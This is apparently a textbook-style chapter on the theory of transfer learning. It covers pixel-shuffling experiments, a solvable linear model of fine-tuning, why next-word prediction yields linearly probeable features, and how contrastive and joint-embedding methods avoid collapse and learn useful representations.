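Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to remove useful features while keeping the other benefits of pretraining. They also started from a network trained on ImageNet labels, and fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, simple drawings and chest X-rays. For the main test, they cut each downstream image into equal blocks, shuffled them, and trained and tested on the shuffled images. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact. Shuffling single pixels removes all shapes and preserves only the collection of pixel colours, so a detector for edges or wheels has nothing to detect.

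On photographs and clip art, the relative accuracy gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as we would expect if much of the gain comes from reusing visual features. The gain did not shrink this way on the drawings. Networks that started from random weights learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller, while pretrained networks learned at a fairly steady speed, even on shuffled pixels.

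So part of the benefit, especially the speed, does not depend on visual features. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed it to "low-level statistics", meaning properties of the pixel values that survive shuffling. Well-scaled weights could also explain it, as earlier work on medical images had suggested. The shuffling test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because either effect would remain after shuffling.

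Speed and accuracy also diverged when the team fine-tuned from earlier stages of pretraining. The gain in speed levelled off after about 10 passes through ImageNet, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving noticeably until about the 60th.

The team then mixed the weights of two finished networks, Θ and Θ′, using (1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′ with λ ranging from 0 to 1. Mixtures of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights worked about as well as the originals, but mixtures of two networks trained from scratch worked much worse, even when both had started from the same random weights. Pretraining therefore does more than give two networks a shared starting point, which is not enough to keep them in the same region of weight space. This agrees with Erhan and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning rarely moves a network out of the region where pretraining put it.

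*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also redraws the weights to isolate the effect of their size, using a network pretrained on artificial sequences. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones did slightly better on a second artificial task than an ordinary random start, and so did the pretrained weights in shuffled order. Only the intact pretrained weights reached nearly perfect accuracy.

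*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) studies an extreme case where a network memorises one set of random labels and then another. No feature can predict random labels, yet the first round helps with the second. Growth in the weights explained all of the benefit in the fully connected layers, where every input affects every output, but not in the convolutional layers. Weight size therefore matters, and comparisons with randomly initialised networks can mislead if they ignore it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found the same weakness in work on language models, where the gains from first training on artificial data depended on how the comparison network was initialised.

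### A model with an exact solution

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, studied a network simple enough that they could calculate when transfer helps. The network only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The right answer is β_s·x plus noise in the pretraining task and β_t·x plus noise in the downstream task. Both β_s and β_t have length 1, and the angle θ between them measures how closely the tasks are related.

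Pretraining here uses labels and unlimited data, so this is a model of transfer in general, not of self-supervised learning. If pretraining starts from very small weights, the hidden layers keep only one feature of the input, β_s·x.

The downstream task has n labelled examples. Write γ for n/d and σ² for the variance of the noise. The expected errors on new examples are:

- from scratch, E₀ = (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) if n is less than d, and E₀ = σ²/(γ − 1) if n is greater;
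- with frozen features and a new output layer, sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2);
- with fine-tuning, E₀ + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ) if n is less than d, and E₀ otherwise.

The term sin²θ is the part of the downstream task that the frozen feature cannot express, and more labels do not remove it. Fine-tuning does not have this limit, but it helps only when labels are scarce and θ is less than 60° (cos θ > ½).

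The 60° condition comes from comparing how far each starting point is from β_t. With fewer examples than dimensions, the labels determine only some directions of the solution, and the rest depend on the starting weights. Training from scratch starts near zero, at a squared distance of about 1 from β_t. Fine-tuning starts at β_s, at a squared distance of 2 − 2cos θ, which is less than 1 exactly when θ is below 60°.

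The table gives the errors for d = 500 and σ = 0.2. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Downstream task | Labels | From scratch | Frozen feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related (cos θ = 0.8) | 100 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Closely related (cos θ = 0.8) | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Weakly related (cos θ = 0.3) | 100 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Exact reverse (cos θ = −1) | 100 | 0.81 | under 0.001 | 3.21 |

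In the last row, the right answer is the pretraining answer with its sign changed. The pretrained feature is perfect for this task because a new output layer only has to learn one negative number. But the pretrained weights are a very poor starting point for fine-tuning, because they have the wrong sign in all 500 dimensions and 100 labels are too few to correct them all. Good features and good starting weights are therefore different things, even when the same pretraining produces both.

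The reversed task also shows why similarity between datasets can be a misleading guide to whether features transfer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two datasets, equals |β_s − β_t|²/(2σ²) in this model. It is 25 for an unrelated task (θ = 90°) and 50 for the reversed one, even though the frozen feature is useless for the unrelated task and perfect for the reversed one. Tahir and colleagues proved more generally that, for any task and any chosen distance, some other task at least that far away needs only the same features.

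Once n exceeds d, fine-tuning in this model gives no advantage, because only one solution fits the data best and training finds it from any starting weights. The detectors that He and colleagues trained behaved much like this on large datasets. But Erhan and colleagues' pretrained networks kept their lead even with almost unlimited data, probably because training could settle in many separate solutions, while the linear model has only one.

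Real encoders also keep far more than one feature. Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small nonlinear network. With a frozen encoder, features missing from pretraining kept the error from falling below a certain level. Networks whose features had specialised less during pretraining could do at least as well as networks trained from scratch.

### Why frozen encoders are different

When a pretrained model is fully fine-tuned, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from its features. The size of the pretrained weights contributes a little, mostly by speeding up training, and the rest of the gain tends to shrink as the number of labels grows. Freezing the encoder removes most of this uncertainty. Its weights don't change on the downstream task, so they can't help by being a better starting point for training.

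The linear probe's own starting weights hardly matter. Its usual training error has no poor local minima, so with enough training any start leads to an equally good fit. The overall size of the representation matters little too. If every number in h is multiplied by a constant c, the probe can divide its weights by c and compute the same score, because (w/c)·(ch) = w·h. When the same probe does better on one encoder than on another, the difference must therefore come from what h encodes and how easily a weighted sum can extract it. This applies to DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 in the previous section's linear tests.

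An encoder with random weights also computes features, and some may be useful by chance. Erhan and colleagues suggested that random features could beat pretrained ones in very small layers, where pretraining might use the limited capacity for input variations irrelevant to the labels. So the right baseline for measuring what pretraining contributed to a frozen encoder is a frozen random encoder of the same architecture, not guessing.

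## Why does predicting missing words produce features useful for other language tasks?

The usual explanation starts with the linguists Zellig Harris and John Firth, who argued in the 1950s that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal much of its meaning. For example, someone who reads that a cook peeled, chopped and fried a skirret can guess that a skirret is a vegetable. Their idea is now known as the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

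A network that predicts missing words can exploit the same regularity, because "carrot" and "parsnip" are both likely after "peel the". But the hypothesis alone doesn't explain transfer. It is about single words, while most downstream tasks are about sentences or documents, and it gives no reason why a linear probe should be able to read off the answer. (It also covers only text. Whether a network trained on pictures arrives at the same similarities is a separate question.)

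### From a representation to word probabilities

Most language models end with the same simple step, the softmax head. Write X for the context, meaning the words the network can see, and v for a word that might fill the gap. (The vocabulary really consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The network then computes

p(v | X) = exp(E_v · Θ(X)) / Σ_u exp(E_u · Θ(X)),

where the sum runs over every word u in the vocabulary. Θ(X) is the encoder's representation of the context. E_v is the embedding of the word v, a list of numbers of the same length, and it stays the same in every context. The network learns both. A word gets a high probability when its embedding has a large dot product with Θ(X), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

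If we divide the probabilities of two words and take the logarithm, the denominators cancel:

log [p(great | X) / p(awful | X)] = (E_great − E_awful) · Θ(X).

The right-hand side is a linear probe, w·h + b, with w = E_great − E_awful and b = 0. So a linear probe can compute the log odds between any two words from the representation h. If a downstream label depends on such odds, the probe can use them to predict the label.

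### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) developed this idea into a theory in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. They noticed that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completion. To find out whether a film review is favourable, we can add "This film was" to the end and look at the probabilities of the next word. The probabilities below are invented.

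| Next word | After a favourable review | After an unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| wonderful | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The difference p(great) − p(awful) is 0.07 after the favourable review and −0.03 after the unfavourable one, so its sign gives the label. The signs of the log odds, log 8 ≈ 2.1 and log 0.4 ≈ −0.9, give the same labels.

A classifier that uses only two words is crude, so Saunshi and colleagues allow a weight for every word in the vocabulary, including "boring" and "amazing". They call a task (τ, B)-natural if some linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities has an average loss of at most τ, with no weight larger than B in absolute value. The theory allows the hinge loss, for example, which is zero when the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

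Suppose a language model's prediction error is ε above the lowest possible value. The theorem then guarantees that a linear classifier on the model's own probabilities can reach

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The number γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. If γ is 0.01, every text in the task is at least one hundredth as probable in pretraining as it is in the task. The proof has three steps:

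1. If the model's prediction error on a text is close to the minimum, its word probabilities are close to the true ones. A classifier with weights of at most B then gives nearly the same score on both. The squared difference is at most 2B² times the excess error on that text.
2. The value ε is an average over all the pretraining text. In the worst case the whole error falls on the texts that belong to the task, which multiplies it by 1/γ.
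3. The classification loss changes no faster than the score, so taking the square root gives a limit on the extra loss.

Any explanation of transfer must assume something about how labels relate to inputs, and this theorem assumes that τ is small. If the labels are random, τ is large and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

The bound is also very loose. In the example, the smaller difference in probability is 0.03, so the classifier needs weights of 1/0.03, or about 33, to reach a score of size 1. With τ = 0, γ = 0.01 and an excess error ε of 0.01 per word, measured with natural logarithms, the bound is 47, although a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. To guarantee a loss of 0.1, ε would have to be below 0.00000005. Saunshi and colleagues proved a sharper version for models whose errors are spread more evenly, but even with γ = 1, guaranteeing the same loss in the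 example would require an ε of about 0.000005.

The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what should help than for calculating how much it helps. Lower prediction error should help, and so should pretraining text that resembles the task. Adding a prompt such as "This film was" after a review should help because it makes words that show the reviewer's opinion more probable. Without the prompt, the next word is more likely to be "The" than "great". If the probabilities in the table were ten times smaller, B and the second term of the bound would both have to be ten times larger.

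Saunshi and colleagues tested these ideas on a small version of GPT-2. They kept the network frozen and trained only a linear classifier, except in the last row of the table. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Classifier input | Film reviews, 2 classes | Film reviews with prompt | News, 4 classes | News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole representation (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
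| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 768 random mixtures of all the word probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

Using only about thirty well-chosen words gives scores within seven points of those from the whole representation, which is good evidence that these two tasks are close to sentence completion. The prompt also raised most of the scores.

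But the full representation does better than the theory can explain. For softmax models, the main theorem covers a different set of 768 numbers, the average of the word embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. Without a prompt, a classifier using these averages scored 83.3% on the reviews and 84.6% on the news, four to six points below one using the full representation. Saunshi and colleagues showed that the two would be linearly related if the logarithm of the softmax denominator were a quadratic function of Θ. In GPT-2 the relation was only rough, and the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the averages unexplained, depending on the texts. Saunshi and colleagues left open why the full representation does better.

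### What the word embeddings record

The distributional hypothesis is about which contexts a word occurs in, while the network is trained to do the reverse and predict a word from its context. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, connects the two with Bayes' rule:

p(X | v) = p(v | X) · p(X) / p(v).

A model that predicts words accurately therefore also implies an accurate account of the contexts in which each common word occurs. Wang compares two words by the Hellinger distance H between their context distributions, where

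H² = 1 − Σ_X √(p(X | v₁) · p(X | v₂)).

H is 0 if the words have exactly the same distribution over contexts and 1 if they never share a context. Suppose the two reviews in the example are the only contexts and are equally common. Then 80% of the uses of "great" come after the favourable review, compared with 86% for "wonderful" and 17% for "awful". The distance is 0.05 between "great" and "wonderful" and 0.48 between "great" and "awful". If the context were only the words "This film was", without the review before them, the distance between any two of these words would be 0.

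Wang proved that a softmax head ties these distances to the distances between embeddings:

H = √(1 − exp(−c·|E_v₁ − E_v₂|²)), give or take √(ε / min(p(v₁), p(v₂))).

Here ε is the average prediction error, p(v) is how often the word v occurs, and c lies between two positive constants that depend on the network. c stays above zero only if the context representations vary along every direction that separates the embeddings. The distance between two words' embeddings then reflects how different their contexts are.

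The error term is larger for rarer words. With ε = 0.0001, it is 0.1 for a word that makes up 1% of the text and 1 for a word that makes up 0.01%. H can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about the rarer word.

Wang also ran a simulation small enough to calculate the true distances exactly. The artificial language had 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, and each token depended on the three before it. Wang trained a small transformer on 500,000 examples without any information about the groups. For all 120 pairs of groups, Wang compared the distance between the groups' average embeddings with the true distance between their contexts. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement improved as the prediction error fell.

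The theorem doesn't guarantee this result because its error term is too large. The lowest prediction error Wang reports is about 0.07, and the average token makes up 1/48 of the text, which gives an error term of about 1.9. Training therefore organised the embeddings better than the theorem guarantees, and the proof can't fully explain why.

### From word odds to a linear probe

The identity for "great" and "awful" works for one pair of words, but a class usually has many words that indicate it. Wang extends the argument to groups of words, using the task of labelling a position in a text from its context. In "travelled to Jordan", for example, the probe must predict from the surrounding words whether the position of "Jordan" holds a place name.

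Some words, such as "Qatar", indicate the class "place". The evidence for the class is the total probability of such words in that position, weighted by how strongly each one indicates it. If these words occur in similar contexts, they have nearly the same embedding E, so each has a probability of roughly exp(E · Θ(X)) divided by a shared denominator. The logarithm of the weighted total is then close to a linear function of Θ(X) minus the logarithm of the denominator, which is the same for every class and cancels when the probe compares classes.

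Wang's guarantee limits how much more often the probe errs than the best possible classifier. The limit is a constant times

(a/n + 2ε/ρ + D⁴R⁴/16 + kδ) raised to a power between ½ and 1.

- a/n is the cost of having only n labelled examples.
- 2ε/ρ comes from errors in predicting words, where ρ is the least total evidence that any context provides.
- D⁴R⁴/16 comes from differences between the embeddings of words that favour the same class. D is the largest such difference, and R is the largest size of Θ(X).
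- kδ measures how far the true labels depart from the evidence in the words.

The numbers a and k are constants, and more labels shrink only a/n. The assumption about the labels enters through δ, as it does through τ in the theory of Saunshi and colleagues.

The theorem also assumes that the labelled texts come from the same distribution as the pretraining text, that every word has some minimum frequency, and that near ties between classes are uncommon. The analysis uses exact averages over all possible text, as if the data were unlimited, and does not explain how training reaches the assumed prediction error. Wang calls this an idealisation and notes that limited data may matter most for rare words. Nobody has yet measured how closely large language models follow these bounds.

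### Features that do not help with the next word

Trained language models encode features that seem useless for predicting the next word. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) investigated where these features come from. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if an optimal predictor of the next word could do without it.

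A transformer computes a representation at every position in the text, and later positions can use the earlier ones through attention. Rofin and colleagues showed that the training signal, the gradient that tells the program how to change the weights, splits exactly into three parts for any chosen position:

- Direct learning comes from the error in predicting the very next word.
- Pre-caching comes from errors on later words, whose predictions use the representation at this position.
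- Circuit sharing comes from computations that bypass this representation. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps somewhere else can appear here too.

In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Knowing that the previous token was "A" can't help the network predict the next token in the first half, but it needs this information to predict the second half. When they blocked the signal from later positions, their two-layer networks could not learn the task.

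A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes recovered the state of these squares better than chance, but less accurately than the state of squares that do have an effect. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to representing the irrelevant squares, while the direct signal's contribution was indistinguishable from zero.

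For natural language, the team trained small models on simple children's stories. Blocking the signal from later words raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, so ordinary training clearly relies on that signal. Yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from models trained with and without it. Only one of the features they tested, how far into the story an excerpt began, came to depend on pre-caching during training. This helps explain why the representation of one position can be useful for tasks about a whole document, although a single feature in very small models is weak evidence.

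Large models are too expensive to retrain for such tests. Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, and compared the effect on the next word with the effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more often related to code and other formal text. They also measured how well the representation at one position predicts words up to five places further on. Surprisingly, the features with the largest effect on later predictions contributed less to this ability than the others. So the ability to anticipate later words probably comes from features that happen to be useful at several positions, rather than from information stored for that purpose.

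### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

The features may come from the contexts in which words occur, which include both which words appear together and their order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the benefit depends on word order. They pretrained a BERT-type network with 125 million weights on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. For comparison, they pretrained another on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes nearly all information about which words occur together. They then fine-tuned every network on unshuffled examples.

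| Pretraining text | Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Same meaning despite swapped words? (PAWS) | Is the sentence acceptable? (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.5 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31.1 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 | 0.9 |
| No pretraining | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 | 8.1 |

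The first three columns give percentages correct, and the last gives a correlation with human judgements, multiplied by 100. On all the tasks scored by percentage correct, shuffling lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, and replacing the text with random words lowered them by 18. Most of the benefit on these tests therefore comes from learning which words occur together in a sentence. That supports the distributional hypothesis but slightly weakens the sentence-completion account, because a network trained only on shuffled sentences has not been trained to continue "This film was", yet it still does well after fine-tuning.

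Fine-tuning is also the main weakness of the experiment, because the networks could learn word order from the normal examples at that stage. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the tasks may not need much information about word order anyway. When they tested grammar without training a classifier, the networks pretrained on shuffled text did worse than the normal one. They also did worse on CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is acceptable, but the gap of 21 points is uncertain because scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 21 for normal text).

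### Tasks that are not sentence completions

The theorem of Saunshi and colleagues covers only text classification with frozen features. Some other tasks require choosing among positions in a passage, as in finding the answer to a SQuAD question, or among possible links between words, as in parsing a sentence. A few next-word probabilities aren't enough to make these choices.

Even some classification tasks don't fit this explanation well. Writers rarely follow a sentence with a judgment of its grammar, so the words that would express that judgment are very improbable, and a classifier would need enormous weights to use their probabilities. Yet pretraining helps with this task, as GPT-1's score on it showed. A better explanation is that a network needs some grammar to predict the next word, so it learns grammatical features that a classifier can reuse. This is plausible and fits what Rofin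 and colleagues found about parts of speech, but it hasn't been proved.

Whether a task is natural depends partly on what people write, because the definition uses the probabilities with which real text continues. A prompt could turn almost any question into a completion, for example "The number of words in this review is even: true or false?", but hardly anyone writes such a sentence with the correct answer after it. The theory therefore can't list the natural tasks in advance, and the only way to find out whether a task is natural is to test it.

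Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a theory that does not require a word for every label. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, generate both the context and the next word. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the concepts. Under their conditions, the representation is approximately

Θ(X) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | X); log p(z₂ | X); …] + b,

where A is a matrix and b is a constant list of numbers. In other words, the representation is a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This would explain why linear probes so often find them.

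However, the conditions are strict. The context must settle nearly all the concepts, and ambiguous text does not. The probabilities of the concepts must also be nearly the same whichever word comes next. Sentiment seems to break this condition. In the invented example, 80% of the uses of "great" follow a favourable review, but only 17% of the uses of "awful" do. Even if the formula holds, it is not enough to recover the concepts without labels, because many combinations of concepts and matrices give the same representation, especially when there are more concepts than numbers in Θ(X). Liu, Gao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one context.

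### What word prediction can fail to identify

A representation is identifiable if the objective determines it uniquely, up to a stated change such as a rotation. Word prediction with a softmax head does not determine even the distances between embeddings. As Wang points out, we can multiply every Θ(X) by an invertible matrix A and every E_v by the transposed inverse of A without changing the dot products, and therefore without changing the predictions or the loss. The embeddings, however, may be stretched tenfold in one direction. A linear probe can undo this by adjusting its weights, as long as training does not penalise large weights, but a classifier that picks the nearest class average cannot. Networks with equal loss can also transfer unequally for reasons other than a change of coordinates.

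Even a perfect predictor of missing words may not reveal the process that produced the text. *Masked prediction tasks* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) studied hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each state produces a visible token with certain probabilities. A perfect predictor of one token from one other does not determine those probabilities, because it depends on a product of matrices, and different matrices can have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Training on several such tasks at once, including predicting backwards and skipping a token, does not remove the ambiguity.

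Predicting two tokens jointly from a third does remove this ambiguity, because it produces a three-way table of numbers that, under mild conditions, can be broken down into its parts in only one way. Predicting one observation from another is enough if each state produces a vector of continuous numbers with normally distributed noise, and the states' average vectors all have the same known length. All these results assume that the predictor has exactly the right mathematical form, which nobody can assume for a language model and real text.

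A model can also predict missing words almost perfectly and still be wrong about how common different kinds of text are. Cai and Shi (2026) call this mode blindness in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*. Suppose half of all documents are code and half are prose, but a model's probabilities imply that 80% are code. When the model predicts a document with no words visible, this error raises its average log loss by 0.22. But once the visible words make code a million times more likely than prose, or the reverse, the error barely affects the model's predictions. Cai and Shi proved that when large contexts reveal the type of document this clearly, the extra loss from wrong proportions shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

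An experiment tested this with sequences of 63 symbols, training only the model's estimate of the proportions. When 31 symbols were always visible, the theory predicted that halving the error would take about 1.1 billion training steps, and the error had not halved after 100,000. When only one symbol was visible in 10% of the examples, the error halved after 776 steps.

Predicting the next word is less vulnerable to this mistake, because the model has to predict the opening words of each document with little or no context. Its total loss over a document therefore includes the full penalty for wrong proportions. In a 1,000-word document, however, a penalty of 0.22 adds only about 0.0002 to the average loss per word, which is easy to miss. The mistake also does little harm to a linear probe, since an encoder can separate code from prose perfectly even if the model misjudges how common each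 is.

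## Why does matching two views of the same thing produce useful features?

A network that predicts missing words chooses from a fixed list of answers, the vocabulary. Photographs have no such list. Joint-embedding methods get around this by using a second view of the same photograph as the target, so the network compares representations and never has to predict a pixel. One training step goes like this:

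1. The program makes two views of a photograph, x and x⁺.
2. The encoder turns them into two representations, f(x) and f(x⁺).
3. The objective rewards the encoder for making f(x) and f(x⁺) similar.
4. Some further device prevents collapse.

Without the last item, a collapsed encoder would get a perfect score, because all positive pairs would agree.

### How to prevent collapse

Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, use negative examples, which are views of other photographs. The encoder has to make x more similar to its partner x⁺ than to the negatives. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, study a widely used form of the loss, in which every representation has length 1:

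L = average of −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ].

The sum runs over M negatives, x₁⁻ to x_M⁻. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The formula is the same softmax that a language model uses, but with other photographs in place of the vocabulary.

With three negatives and τ = 0.5, a collapsed encoder makes every dot product 1, so the loss is log 4, or 1.39, the same as guessing at random among four candidates. If the dot product is instead 0.9 with the partner and 0.1 with each negative, the loss is 0.47. More negatives make the task harder, and MoCo has used as many as 65,536.

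VICReg and Barlow Twins don't use negatives. Their objectives penalise any number in the representation that hardly varies between photographs, which rules out a constant encoder. They also penalise correlations between the numbers, because otherwise the encoder could output a thousand copies of one varying number. W-MSE, a related method, whitens each batch of representations by rescaling and mixing the numbers so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated.

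In BYOL, a student network learns to predict the representation that a teacher network gives to the other view, and the teacher's weights gradually follow the student's. SimSiam has no separate teacher, but the training signal passes through only one of its two branches. Both avoid collapse in practice, as HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. The reason is less obvious, since a constant student would still match a constant teacher perfectly. Something about the course of training keeps the network away from that solution.

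Preventing collapse only ensures that the representation varies. It doesn't explain why the variation should have anything to do with plant disease.

### Two views as two members of a class

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on hidden categories, which they call latent classes. They assume that the two members of a positive pair are drawn independently from the same latent class, and that a negative comes from a class picked at random. The downstream tasks use the same classes.

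With one negative, the loss is low when f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) is large. The difference f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) therefore acts as the weights of a linear classifier built from one example of each class. Averaging over many examples of each class gives better weights, because for the losses in the theorem, the loss at an average is never higher than the average loss. It follows that

average loss on two-class tasks ≤ (L − q)/(1 − q),

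plus a term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow. Here q is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and the scale is such that a collapsed encoder has a loss of 1. With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.33.

The q in the formula comes from collisions, in which the negative belongs to the same class as x and training pushes apart two examples that belong together. Arora and colleagues constructed small cases where, because of collisions, an encoder that maps everything to zero has a lower contrastive loss than an available encoder that separates two classes perfectly. They also found that extra negatives stopped helping after a point. Wang and Isola object that in practice, more negatives have consistently improved the features.

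When there are many classes, a negative rarely comes from the same class as the example it is compared with. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) compares a common variant of the contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to leave out negatives from the same class. With C equally common classes, the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100.

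This result holds for every way of sorting the photographs into C equal classes, including random ones, so it can't explain why the features suit real categories. Similar losses also don't guarantee equally good features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a linear probe trained on 100 labels per class scored 61.7% with the contrastive encoder and 73.7% with the encoder whose negatives had been filtered by label.

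The main weakness of the latent-class theory is its independence assumption. Two crops of one photograph share a leaf, a background and lighting, which two photographs of the same disease normally don't. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by drawing each pair from a labelled class. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, a classifier based on class averages scored 92.0% with features learned from these pairs, compared with 95.9% with features from supervised training. This supports the theory for pairs that meet its assumption, but doesn't explain why crops work.

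### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola made no assumption about classes and asked what the contrastive loss itself rewards. They proved that as the number of negatives M grows, L − log M approaches

−(1/τ) · E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[ log E′[exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)] ],

where E is an average over photographs and views, and E′ is an average over x⁻ alone. The first term measures alignment and is lowest when both views of every pair get the same representation. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations are spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1, if an encoder can achieve that. A collapsed encoder is perfectly aligned and as far from uniform as possible.

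To test whether alignment and uniformity matter, Wang and Isola trained hundreds of encoders with different mixtures of objectives. The most accurate encoders did well on both. They also continued training an encoder that had first been trained with a poorly chosen temperature. Its accuracy fell when they improved only alignment or only uniformity, and rose when they improved both.

Optimising the two measures directly, without the contrastive loss, gave slightly better image features. For example, accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet rose from 72.8% to 74.6%. It worked less well for sentences, where accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.5% to 73.8%.

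However, alignment and uniformity aren't enough to make features useful. An encoder could assign each photograph a random point on the sphere and map all views of the photograph to that point. It would be perfectly aligned and, with enough photographs, almost perfectly uniform. But photographs of rust would be scattered among the others, so labelling five of them would not help identify a sixth. A real network might never learn such an encoder, but then its features would be useful partly because of its architecture, not just the loss.

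The random encoder also cannot be aligned if it gives different points to two photographs that can produce the same view. An encoder has only one representation for that view, so to be aligned it must give both photographs the same point.

### The graph of overlapping views

HaoChen and colleagues built their theory on such overlaps. Their graph has one node for every possible view, and each link between two views is weighted by the probability that they come up as a positive pair. A tight crop of one rusty leaf may look just like a crop of another, which in turn overlaps with a third. Long chains of these overlaps can connect photographs that have no view in common. Crops that could come from either a rusty or a healthy leaf are rarer, so links between those groups should be weak.

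They then propose a contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than the usual one:

L(f) = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

Write w(x, x′) for the weight of a link and w(x) for the probability of a view. Expanding the square below shows that, apart from a constant, the loss equals

Σ [ w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) − √(w(x)w(x′)) · f(x)·f(x′) ]²,

summed over all pairs of views. The first term in the bracket is an entry in a fixed matrix with one row and one column per view. The second is an entry in the matrix that the encoder produces from k numbers per view. Minimising the loss makes the encoder's matrix fit the fixed one as closely as possible, and by a classical theorem the best fit uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.) The encoder may rescale and mix these eigenvectors,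 but a linear probe can compensate.

An invented example shows what the eigenvectors look like. Suppose photographs of leaves vary in only two ways: the leaf is rusty or healthy, and the light is warm or cool. All four combinations are equally common. Two views of one photograph agree about rust 95% of the time, because a crop sometimes gives the wrong impression. They agree about the light only 60% of the time, because the training program changes the colours at random. If one view shows rust in warm light, the probabilities for the other view are:

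| Other view | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rust, warm light | 57% |
| Rust, cool light | 38% |
| Healthy, warm light | 3% |
| Healthy, cool light | 2% |

The matrix for this example has four eigenvectors. One gives every view the same number and has eigenvalue 1. Another is +1 for rust and −1 for healthy, with eigenvalue 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The eigenvector for warm and cool light has eigenvalue 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the product of the rust and light eigenvectors has eigenvalue 0.18. An encoder with k = 2 therefore keeps the constant eigenvector and the one that separates rust from healthy, although it was trained without labels.

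In their main theorem, HaoChen and colleagues prove that if k is at least twice the number of downstream classes, the error of a linear probe is at most α/ρ², up to constants and logarithmic factors.

- α is the error of a classifier that has to name the class from a single view. It is small if views rarely look as if they belong to another class.
- ρ measures how well connected the graph is. Divide the views into k/2 groups so that as little link weight as possible leaves the leakiest group. ρ is the share of that group's link weight that leaves it.

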